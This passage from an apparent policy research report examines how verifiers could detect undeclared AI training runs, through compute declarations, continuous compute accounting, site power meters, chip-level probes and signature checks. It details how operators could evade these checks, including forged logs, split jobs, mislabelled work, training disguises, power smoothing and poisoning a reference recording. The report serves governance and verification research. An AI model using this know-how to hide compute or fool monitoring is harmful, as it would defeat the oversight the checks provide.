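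An approval rule would come earlier than any of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal that states ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only with approval and monitoring. The imagined site would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the agreement would leave unmonitored, would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP using 16-bit numbers.

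Requiring approval makes the operator wait while officials review the run. If the operator only has to give notice, training continues during the review, and a verifier that needs three weeks to decide loses three weeks of warning time. The drawback of requiring approval is that there would be many applications. The Commission puts the compute typically needed for a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, at 10^23 FLOP, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would start requiring approval. A less burdensome compromise would be to require notice a fixed period before training, say 30 days, for runs above a higher threshold. None of the rules in the table includes such a waiting period.

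### Disclosure that continues through the run

A single declaration suits a large pretraining run with a planned start. It works much less well for RL and frequent updates, because the chips may move between training and serving customers from day to day. The company could instead account continuously for all of its computing.

Dean and Larsen worked out such a scheme in November 2026. The company first logs every job on its chips in a database, with the chip type, the time window, the person or account responsible, and the number of GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). The entry for a research job must also link to its code, its data, and any AI agent that started it. For a job that answers questions, the company records the model used and whether the output later feeds into training. That last detail helps because text written for a customer can become training data months later.

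The company then converts the different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories. "Capabilities" work covers anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In the scheme's example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and development, 4% to other research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to checking for misuse. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds into training, and 7% is idle. The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it classified as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor checks the result.

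Individual runs would appear in the database but not in the published percentages. Pretraining on 100,000 chips for two weeks uses 33.6 million GPU-hours, and the log would have to connect those hours to a person, a program and a set of data. To hide the run, the company would have to forge the entries or split them among many false projects. An auditor with access to the database could therefore find a run that the company had not declared separately.

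Dean and Larsen think the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. No company has yet tried the scheme, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

Even if the figure is right, its usefulness depends on the rule being enforced. The scheme's main purpose is to enforce a cap on capabilities work, and its designers discuss a cap of 15% of compute. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, the true share could be 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows but still far below the 66% in the example. The same error is much more serious when the aim is to find a single forbidden run. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them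 within that error. If each ran at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, those chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, in 48 days.

Anthropic's disclosure is a first attempt at this kind of accounting. In September 2026 the company estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20 had gone to safety research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays the company's caveats. The 6% excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and compute for safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. The share is also a poor measure of effort because safety research tends to need less compute than training. Anthropic calls the measures prototypes and says that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks.

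The company also published a figure of about 12%, but news outlets disagree about what it means. According to IT之家, it is the share of AI-conducted research that was about safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work. A verifier could not test the figure without knowing which claim the company had made.

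The disclosure came late for a warning. Anthropic published it on September 17, 59 days after the week it describes. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips could have started after that week and finished a month before publication. The disclosure also covers only one week, so it cannot show whether research was using a growing share of the company's chips. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That may be true, but these percentages came from the company's own records, which outsiders would need to access to verify them.

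### What an operator can get wrong or hide

The operator fills in the declaration, so the most obvious check is to compare it with outside figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that five large developers use, including chips they rent from other companies. If a company's declarations added up to half of Epoch AI's estimate, a verifier would have good reason to ask about the rest. Small gaps would mean little, because outside estimates have errors too. Rented chips need particular care. Dean and Larsen count the use of outside compute among the evasions that worry them most, and they want companies to state explicitly that they are not doing it.

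Personal liability would also help. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with real penalties for false statements. A chief executive who risks punishment for an error has a reason to investigate the company's own staff. Liability would not stop an executive who had decided to lie, and would do little against a state that ran the project itself.

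Even honest estimates of training compute can be wrong, and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. For a declared run of 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, that is 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP either way, almost enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP. Some tolerance is reasonable before training starts, because chips fail and engineers change their plans. But the operator knows much more once the run is under way, and by the end it can count the operations its chips performed. A verifier could accept a 30% error at the start and require, say, 5% in the final report. Otherwise an operator could explain away a hidden second run as an error in its forecast for the first.

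Labels are harder to check than totals, since an operator could describe an RL run as customer service or a capabilities experiment as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that holds even if companies rename or rearrange their work to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they treat projects that use little compute as negligible. The simplest rule that meets their standard would count everything an AI company does. They want a narrower rule so that companies can still spend compute on safety and on serving the public, but companies could mislabel other work to fit each exemption.

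Compute thresholds have the same problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities in counting compute create loopholes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four loopholes: fine-tuning, reusing existing models through methods such as distillation, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and spending more compute when the model is in use.

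The Commission's guidelines close some of these gaps. They treat everything a developer does to a model after pretraining starts as work on the same model, so the compute for a series of small updates is added together. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, a model's attempts during RL should count too. But the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model in distillation, so a developer could spend most of its compute on a larger model it never sells and declare only the smaller one distilled from it. They also exclude safety tests, which is sensible because counting them towards the threshold would give companies a reason to run fewer.

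An operator can also split one job into pieces that each look too small to report. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring and propose a way for cloud providers, which rent out chips, to detect it. The method would not cover an operator that uses its own data centre, because no cloud provider would be there to notice the pattern.

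Research that leads up to a run may go undeclared. The Commission's guidelines, for example, do not count exploratory experiments that only teach the developer's staff how to train more efficiently. Lifland argues that if companies delay only their training runs and keep improving their algorithms, they build up unused advances, and the first run after the delay could bring a sudden jump in ability. A verifier could receive accurate declarations of two runs of equal size, a year apart, and have no warning that the second would produce a far more capable model.

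Commercial secrecy limits what a verifier can ask for and what it can pass on. A rival that knew the number of chips, the planned FLOP and the end date could estimate how strong the next model will be and when to expect it. The proposed American rule would have treated everything companies submitted as confidential, and the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. Such promises may satisfy a company that deals with its own government, but they protect it much less if the verifier is a rival state.

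Confidentiality also makes it harder for everyone else to judge the verifier's conclusions. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. A regulator could similarly receive the full declaration, publish that a run had started and whether it was above the threshold, and state what it was withholding. Sealing the declaration until a dispute arises would protect the operator better, but the verifier would not know the planned compute or end date during the run.

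## Can power measurements show that training is under way?

A power meter gives the verifier evidence that does not come from the operator. The verifier can clamp one around the cables that supply a data centre, seal it against tampering, and read it without access to any code, data or model. Whether the readings reveal training depends mostly on how often the meter takes them.

### What a slow meter shows

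Suppose the meter reports the imagined site's average draw once an hour. The site's 100,000 H100s can use up to 700 watts each, or 70 megawatts in total before cooling and other equipment. During pretraining, the readings would form a high, nearly flat line. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, compare training at this timescale to a large industrial load that hardly varies, with thousands of chips at or near full power for days to months. Inference draw rises and falls over the day and the week with users' habits. The size of the total draw does not distinguish training from inference, because their power needs are comparable.

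The daily pattern is a weaker clue than it seems. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of H100 servers ten times a second. They used the results to simulate a year at a 10-megawatt site for training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data) and a 1-megawatt site for inference. The table gives each site's highest draw of the year divided by its average draw, so a site with constant draw would score 1.

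| Average share of servers in use | Training site | Inference site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

At 40% use and above, the two sites are almost the same by this measure. At 80%, the daily pattern fades at both because most servers are busy around the clock. The simulated training site runs thousands of short jobs a day, so a single run that filled a site would be steadier than the table suggests. A busy inference site can be steady too, but at 80% use the simulated one failed to answer about 15% of requests fast enough, so Vercellino and colleagues expect commercial sites to keep more capacity spare. An operator can fill that spare capacity at night with work that has no deadline, such as bulk testing of a model.

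A verifier would expect a large training run to draw steady power, but many other things also produce a steady draw, so it does not show that training is under way. A deep fall in power every night is more informative, because it means that most of the chips are not in one continuous run. The verifier also needs about a week to establish that there is no daily or weekly pattern, and by then a 29-day run is about a quarter finished and a three-day run is over.

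### The rhythm of an iteration

A faster meter can detect individual training iterations. During each iteration, the chips compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. They stay in step because none can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) puts the frequency of this pattern at 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, or hertz (Hz). In the paper's model, the high-power phase takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power then falls by about 30% on average.

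The regular power swings are large at the site boundary because the chips are synchronized. If 100,000 chips each drop by 210 watts together, the site's draw falls by 21 megawatts. If the same chips rose and fell independently, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical variation would grow only with the square root of the number of chips, to about 66 kilowatts, or roughly 300 times smaller.

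Small-scale measurements on real chips are consistent with servers' power use rising and falling together during training. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 8 to 64 H100s, the variation in power grew in proportion to the number of servers, reaching roughly eight times as much with eight times as many servers. If each server's power had varied independently, the total variation would have grown less than threefold. Their figure covers whole sessions, including start-up and pauses for testing, so it does not isolate the rhythm of training itself.

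Engineers at the largest sites consider the effect a nuisance. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports large power swings across the whole data centre when one pretraining job takes up most of its chips. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Ko and Zhu assume only 30%, so the size of the swings in their model probably doesn't make detection unrealistically easy.

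Groups of servers may also work in step during inference, but *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that these groups tend to be smaller than in training and so cause smaller power swings.

Power measurements might even reveal a training run divided among several sites, because sites working on one job follow the same iteration clock and so share a rhythm. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes looking for this rhythm in readings that grid operators already collect. The method would be less useful if the sites combined their results only occasionally, because their rhythms could then differ.

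### Following a rhythm that drifts

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the rhythm in power draw to test for training. In its scenario, the operator has declared only inference, and the verifier owns a meter on the site's power supply. The operator knows exactly how the test works but cannot tamper with the meter.

They had no readings from a real site, so they simulated the data. For training, they used Ko and Zhu's model, in which the length of each iteration varies randomly by about 10%, and added a slower drift. One faulty chip or congested link can slow every iteration for seconds or hours, and a temperature change can shift the speed over a day.

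They built their own model of power use during inference. A server that answers users keeps adding new requests and dropping finished ones, so its power use varies over a broad range of frequencies with no lasting rhythm. They made these variations large to make the test harder. In each simulated site, the main workload, either training or inference, uses 90% of the power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs use the rest, so even a site without a large training run has faint rhythms in its power use.

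The test splits a five-minute recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping half of the one before. It then calculates the power spectrum of each frame, which measures how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. The test uses only frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, in 23 steps of 0.0625 Hz.

The next calculation finds how far each frequency stands out in its own frame:

L = ln(strength at this frequency) − ln(median strength in this frame)

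A frequency with the median strength gets an L of 0, and one 20 times as strong gets an L of about 3. Comparing each frame with its own median prevents a general rise in the site's power from looking like a rhythm.

If a rhythm never changed, the verifier could look for one frequency that stood out in every frame. Because real rhythms drift, Kimpson and colleagues look for a path that passes through one frequency in each frame and may move up or down between frames. The score of the recording is the score of its best path:

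V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency step that the path occupies in frame j, and λ is the penalty for moving by one step, which they set to 1. The formula adds up how far the path stands out in each frame, subtracts one point for every step it moves, and divides the result by the number of frames. The "max" means that only the best possible path counts.

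Suppose a rhythm has an L of 3 in each of three frames but moves up one step after the first. A path that follows it scores (3 + 3 + 3 − 1) ÷ 3, or 2.67. A path that stays at the original frequency, where L has fallen to 0, scores only 1, so following the rhythm gives a higher score despite the penalty. Random noise doesn't offer the same advantage, because its strong points are scattered across the band and a path is penalized for jumping between them.

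With 36 frames and 23 frequencies, there are far too many paths to try one by one, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best path quickly. Researchers have used it to follow drifting signals in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.

The last step is to choose a threshold, because even a recording without training has a best path. In one simulated inference recording, that path scored 0.73. Kimpson and colleagues generated many recordings of sites without a large run and set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that 1% of them exceeded.

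### Five minutes and a whole day

The test detected every undisguised run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% at the largest drift in the simulation. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift at all, but only 59% with a little drift and 23% with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues' test also came within four percentage points of an approximately ideal test that was given the statistics of both workloads.

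The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had almost the same effect, because when the power cycles once a second, each reading covers a whole high phase and low phase, so the readings barely differ. A meter that filters out fast changes before it takes a reading would need to take about 3.4 readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a meter fitted to an existing site could take about ten a second, well above these rates.

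A false-alarm rate of 1% is still a nuisance if the verifier runs the test all day. There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms. For a long run it is better to combine the windows. Each window gets a value p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated innocent windows that scored at least as high, and then a weight:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The verifier multiplies the weights together as the windows come in, and the alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000. A window with a p of 1% multiplies the product by 5, and an ordinary one with a p of 50% reduces it by about 30%. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 innocent ones has a weight of 35, so two in a row are enough to set off the alarm. An undisguised run could do this in ten minutes.

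This rule is designed to keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1% per run, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, three of 2,000 innocent sites set off an alarm in a day, which is consistent with that rate. The guarantee assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. A background job that ran for weeks at a real site could break this assumption.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated operators that tried to hide their training runs. They tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the five-minute test still detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. The strongest disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of windows, but the combined test caught 44% of the runs that used it after an hour, 75% after six hours and 87% after a full day.

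Of the 200 runs in that experiment, 26 were still undetected after a day, and for 25 of them the evidence did not grow on average. The 87% detection rate is therefore close to the most this test could achieve against this disguise, even with longer monitoring.

In a trial with a small language model of 30 million parameters, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93%, or by 81% after Kimpson and colleagues adjusted the training settings to suit it. Another disguise required 267% more compute, and within six hours the day-long test had detected every run that used it. With 93% more compute, a run that could have finished in 29 days would take 56 days on the same chips, so the verifier would gain almost four weeks. But nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a model thousands of times larger.

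With a power meter already in place, there is almost no delay in detecting an undisguised run. In the earlier example, the verifier was ready to act on day 22. If detection took one day instead of seven, the verifier would be ready on day 16. That is still too late for a three-day run, but it leaves 13 days to act in a 29-day run.

### Closer to the chip

A meter on the site's power supply measures the total power drawn by everything connected to it. Measurements at a single chip give more detail, and two 2026 studies tested them on real hardware.

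Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models in training and inference as well as 25 conditions without AI, including an idle chip. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work, with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. The step in which the chip updates the parameters was especially easy to recognise because it draws less power than the steps around it and does not occur in inference.

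Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. To imitate an operator using an unfamiliar disguise, they tested the program on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% for the hardest. An extra rule aimed at brief parameter updates raised that rate to at least 98%. Because they designed the rule after finding the weakness, the improvement is weaker evidence of how the program would handle a disguise nobody has thought of yet.

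The disguises reduce training speed by 28% to 69%, so a 29-day run would take between 40 and 94 days.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. All the recordings come from one chip, and the inference recordings cover only the processing of prompts, not the writing of answers, which is a large part of a commercial service's work. A verifier would also need access to the inside of the servers, probably all the time, but might not have to probe every chip. If a tenth of the chips at a site were training, a random sample of 100 chips would almost certainly include several of them, provided the operator could not tell which chips had probes.

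Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors already built into Nvidia chips to record nine quantities once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the flow of data to and from the chip. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips working together. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. It performed almost as well with only five seconds of data.

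Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds improving the disguises and the detector in turn. They ended with 20 families of disguise and tested each on a detector trained on the others. The detection rate was above 90% for 15 of the families, but it was 59% for the second hardest and 43% for the hardest, which assumed an operator with a copy of the detector. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the detector caught at least 99.6% of it. That is encouraging because a large run needs thousands of chips, though they never tested more than eight.

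The main weakness of this method is that the operator controls the software that reads the sensors and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and make their result conditional on new hardware protections that would stop the operator from forging, replacing or replaying the readings. An external meter would also help. On a desktop computer, a plug-in power meter recorded extra activity during some disguised runs that the chip's own sensors missed.

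| | Kimpson and colleagues | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of measurement | The site's power supply | Power cables of one chip | Sensors on the chips |
| Readings per second | 2 or more | 10 million | 1 |
| Evidence | Simulated site | One H200 | Nine models of chip |
| Result without disguise | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy |
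| Detection rate for the hardest disguise | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs in a day | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule | 43% |
| Operator must allow | A meter outside the servers | A probe inside the servers | Tamper-proof sensor readings |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each study chose its own workloads and disguises. The last row matters more in practice, because a site meter is by far the easiest of the three to install and protect, but the only one for which the evidence is entirely simulated.

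### How far to trust a simulated site

Ko and Zhu could check their model of training only in general terms, because companies keep site measurements secret. They report that its output resembles public power traces, and that researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta found it consistent with their experience. Kimpson and colleagues rely on these checks and on the published measurements used to choose the model's settings. Their own model of inference has less support, because they have not compared it with measured data. They plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

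Some measured data could help in the meantime. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) contains power recordings of fine-tuning on four H100s and of inference on one. It also proposes a measure of regularity, which is 0 if all the variation in power is at one frequency and 1 if it is spread evenly over all frequencies. Researchers could use this measure to check whether real inference is as irregular as the simulation assumes, although data from a few chips can't show how a whole site behaves.

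The false-alarm rate depends on the inference model, so the 1% figure applies only to a site that behaves like the simulated one. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could instead set the threshold from the site's own recordings. But the verifier would need recordings from a period when it knows the site is not training, and if it distrusts the operator, it might have to inspect the site to be sure. Their alternative is to generate artificial comparison data from each recording.

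Power draw can also rise and fall regularly when no model is being trained. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five workloads other than training, including ordinary scientific computing with a repeating cycle and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. Three detectors, two of them more elaborate versions of the test, labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time. On a real chip, they also found a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz caused by the chip's own power control. They expect this cycle to matter less at a large site, because the controllers of separate chips are not synchronized.

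They propose that the verifier keep a list, for each site, of power rhythms known not to come from training, as gravitational-wave researchers do for sources of noise in their detectors. Making the list would require access to the site's hardware, and the verifier would then have to ignore part of the frequency band. Even with the list, an alarm shows only that something with the timing of training is running. That is a good reason to ask the operator for an explanation, and perhaps to inspect after a day of consistent alarms, but it would be weak grounds for ordering a halt.

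The test can also miss a training run whose power cycle falls outside the band it covers, about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives iteration times of one to ten seconds for training on H100s, and *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows a measured example with a cycle of about 20 seconds. An operator could therefore run iterations too long for the test to detect without trying to hide them.

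Kimpson and colleagues answer that the verifier can search lower frequencies by using longer frames. This adds little time. A frame would have to last 320 seconds to contain 16 cycles of 20 seconds each, and 36 overlapping frames would take about an hour and 40 minutes instead of five minutes. It is unknown whether the test would work as well at these lower frequencies, since cooling and other slow changes might also interfere.

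RL is a more serious gap, because most of its computation is inference and only the updates resemble pretraining. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that RL's power draw also differs from phase to phase. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training, fine-tuning and inference, but not RL, and they exclude any training in which the chips do not work in step. Their detection rates therefore apply to pretraining and similar workloads, not to RL.

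A rhythm in the power draw also doesn't reveal the size of a run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), by the same researchers, addresses that separate problem.

### Batteries and power smoothing

Batteries and other storage between the chips and the meter can even out a site's power draw and remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter. Kimpson and colleagues tested partial smoothing and found that a device that removed half of the swing near the rhythm's frequency made almost no difference to detection. One that removed 90% or more in the middle of the band cut the detection rate to between 45% and 63%. They did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the draw completely, but they accept that it would erase the signal.

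They reply that storage on this scale is expensive, because the operator has to buy equipment that can handle the full swing in power, replace it as it wears out, and pay for the energy lost in every cycle. They add that the verifier can move its meter to the chips' side of the storage, where the rhythm is still intact, or meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

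Research on power grids partly supports the point about cost. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) warns that repeated charging can wear out batteries faster. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) says that the backup batteries data centres already own are not meant for constant smoothing, and it calls high-performance smoothing with dedicated batteries an open challenge.

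But operators may buy power-smoothing equipment for reasons unrelated to verification. Rapid swings of tens of megawatts can disturb the grid, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to possible connection rules that would limit them. A verifier could then hardly treat smoothing as evidence that an operator is hiding training, and an operator that had already bought the equipment could hide training at almost no extra cost.

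Moving the meter works best when the storage stands in its own building or serves a whole row of racks. *EasyRider* proposes rack-level smoothing hardware, and Kimpson and colleagues concede that storage inside the racks would force the meter closer to the chips than they assume. Their reply does not cover software smoothing. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that a software smoother completely removed the pulses of training on a region-sized cluster. The software keeps the chips' own power steadier, so moving the meter would not reveal the pulses. A fast probe or the chip's other sensors might still find signs of training, but the verifier would lose the advantage of a simple meter outside the servers.

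An agreement could address part of this problem by requiring operators to declare their smoothing equipment and software and to give the verifier a metering point on the chips' side of any storage. The verifier would then at least know at which sites a steady power reading is weak evidence against training. Inference causes smaller power swings than training, so the verifier would have reason to ask why a site that had declared only inference used heavy smoothing.

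## Can measurements confirm what was declared, and how much was computed?

A verifier can check whether the chips are doing the kind of work the operator declared, and whether they are doing more work than it declared. An operator can pass one check and fail the other. If it declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP and lets the run continue to 3 × 10^25, it fails only the second check. It fails only the first if it declares 10^25 FLOP of inference and uses that compute for training.

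### The signature check

Kimpson and colleagues look for signs of training in the power draw of a whole site, and Gargiulo and Kulp look for them in that of a single chip. In a signature check, the verifier instead records what the permitted work looks like and later flags whatever departs from the recording.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could make the recording. The operator gives them temporary access to its code. They confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, such as inference on a particular model, while they record the power draw or other signals. After that, the verifier needs only new measurements, as long as these stay close to the recording.

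The method avoids two weaknesses of a classifier, a program that sorts measurements into kinds of work. First, a verifier would normally train a classifier on its own chips, and the classifier might then fail on an operator's different chips and software. Second, an operator can disguise training in many ways. Scher and Thiergart give the example of chips that are 40% busy during training and 20% busy during inference. If the operator slowed its training to 20%, it would match inference but take twice as long, a delay that a state might accept. Under a signature check, the disguised training would have to resemble one of the recorded workloads, which leaves the operator far fewer options.

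Inspectors would not have to see everything the model does. Scher and Thiergart expect a model's inference to look much the same on questions about sport as on questions about cybersecurity, so the operator could use harmless questions for the recording. But the inspectors would still see valuable code, and they would have to return whenever the operator introduced a new kind of workload. As one precaution, Scher and Thiergart consider making inspectors live at the site, with limited contact with their home country.

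### A test on one chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found no earlier experiment that had tried a signature check with sensors outside the chip, and ran one on a single Nvidia H200. A probe around the chip's power cable took about 200,000 readings a second for a total of 23.4 hours across 62 runs. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

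A program divides the recording into five-second windows, with a new window starting every second, and calculates 25 properties of each, such as how the variation in current divides among frequencies. It then scores how much each window differs from recordings of the declared work. The program learns from the first part of those recordings and uses the second part to set a threshold, which is the score that 5% of the second part's windows exceed. The alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

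Kimpson tried five ways to disguise training. One alternated training and inference on the chip, and another ran both side by side. The other three changed the timing of the training steps or lowered the chip's power limit. The program had been given no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not.

On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes among periods of declared inference. The check detected all 188 of the episodes that counted. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. Such a delay uses up almost none of the warning time, even in a three-day run.

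The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, so the result is weaker than it looks. Only 28 minutes were inference, all of it generating text. The check raised no false alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even the rate measured on the idle chip would be a burden at a large site. One alarm per chip every 8.35 hours comes to about 12,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. A verifier that put probes on a random sample of 100 chips would still get about 12 an hour, and would probably wait to see whether alarms persisted before sending anyone to look.

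Kimpson also compared the check with classifiers. One trained on labelled examples from the same chip also found all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of inference. Kimpson then rebuilt two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. One missed the hardest disguise, in which training and inference shared the chip without pauses. The other detected it but labelled every window of prompt reading as training. These failures support Scher and Thiergart's worry about classifiers that are trained on one set of workloads and applied to another.

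The signature check has not had an equally hard test. Kimpson did not try the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble, which mixes a lot of inference with brief updates to a small set of added parameters, and did not adapt the disguises to the check, as a determined operator would. The margin was already thin for the hardest disguise, which scored as low as 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629. The threshold is based on only two short recordings, and Kimpson estimates that other recordings of the same work could have put it as high as 0.641. All the AI work in the test used one model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

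An alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI computing, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. The check also flagged every window of a run that performed the computations for training but discarded each update, so no model improved. An alarm is a reason to ask the operator for an explanation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation without proving a violation. An alarm is stronger evidence if the agreement requires operators to declare every workload.

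### When the reference is wrong

The operator controls the chip while the verifier records the reference, so the recording is an obvious target. It can also go wrong when everyone is honest. Kimpson changed the reference in several ways to see what would happen:

| Fault in the reference | What the check then does | How the verifier could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time is missing from both parts | Sounds the alarm during 99.97% of idle time | The constant alarms |
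| Idle time is in the part that sets the threshold, but not in the part the program learns from | Misses all 188 hidden episodes | A test with known training |
| 90 seconds of training are added to the 28 minutes that set the threshold | Misses the hardest disguise | A test with well-disguised training |
| Four minutes of training are added to the 57 minutes the program learns from | Misses training that updates all the parameters | A test with the same kind of training |

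Inspectors soon notice the first fault because the program flags anything unfamiliar as suspect. If they forget to record the idle chip, the alarm goes off whenever the chip is idle.

The other three faults are silent because the check misses hidden training without raising extra alarms on declared work. The second can occur without cheating. The program has never learned to recognize an idle chip, so it gives idle windows high scores. Those windows also help set the threshold, so they raise it. Hidden training and idle time then both score below the new threshold.

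An operator can exploit the same mechanism. Suppose the threshold is set so that five of 100 windows score above it. If the operator secretly trains during six of those windows, the threshold falls among the training scores, and similar training will pass from then on. In Kimpson's data, 18 windows of training among 340 of declared work were enough to do this.

A verifier can look for silent faults by running known training on the chip and seeing whether the alarm goes off. With a sound reference, the check flagged all the undisguised training. With the second fault in the table, it flagged only 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the problem. With the third fault, it still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but completely missed the hardest disguise. The test can therefore miss a fault if the verifier doesn't think to include the disguises that fault affects. The signature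 check does not have to be trained on examples of hidden training, but the verifier needs such examples to test whether it works.

The better protection is to make sure no training takes place during the recording. Inspectors would have to watch the work and understand the code, and Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that is running. Kimpson likens the problem to verifying nuclear warheads by comparing them with a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is a genuine warhead.

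Inspectors would also need more than one visit. When Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of text generation on one day, the check flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Recordings spread over several days were much more stable. A commercial operator that serves many models would have to let inspectors record each kind of work, and nobody has measured how this burden grows with the number of workloads.

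### Adding up the declared work

A site that has declared a training run needs training in its reference. The fourth fault in the table is then permanent, because a check that accepts the declared training will also accept a second, undeclared run of the same kind on the same chips. To detect the second run, the verifier has to know how much computing took place.

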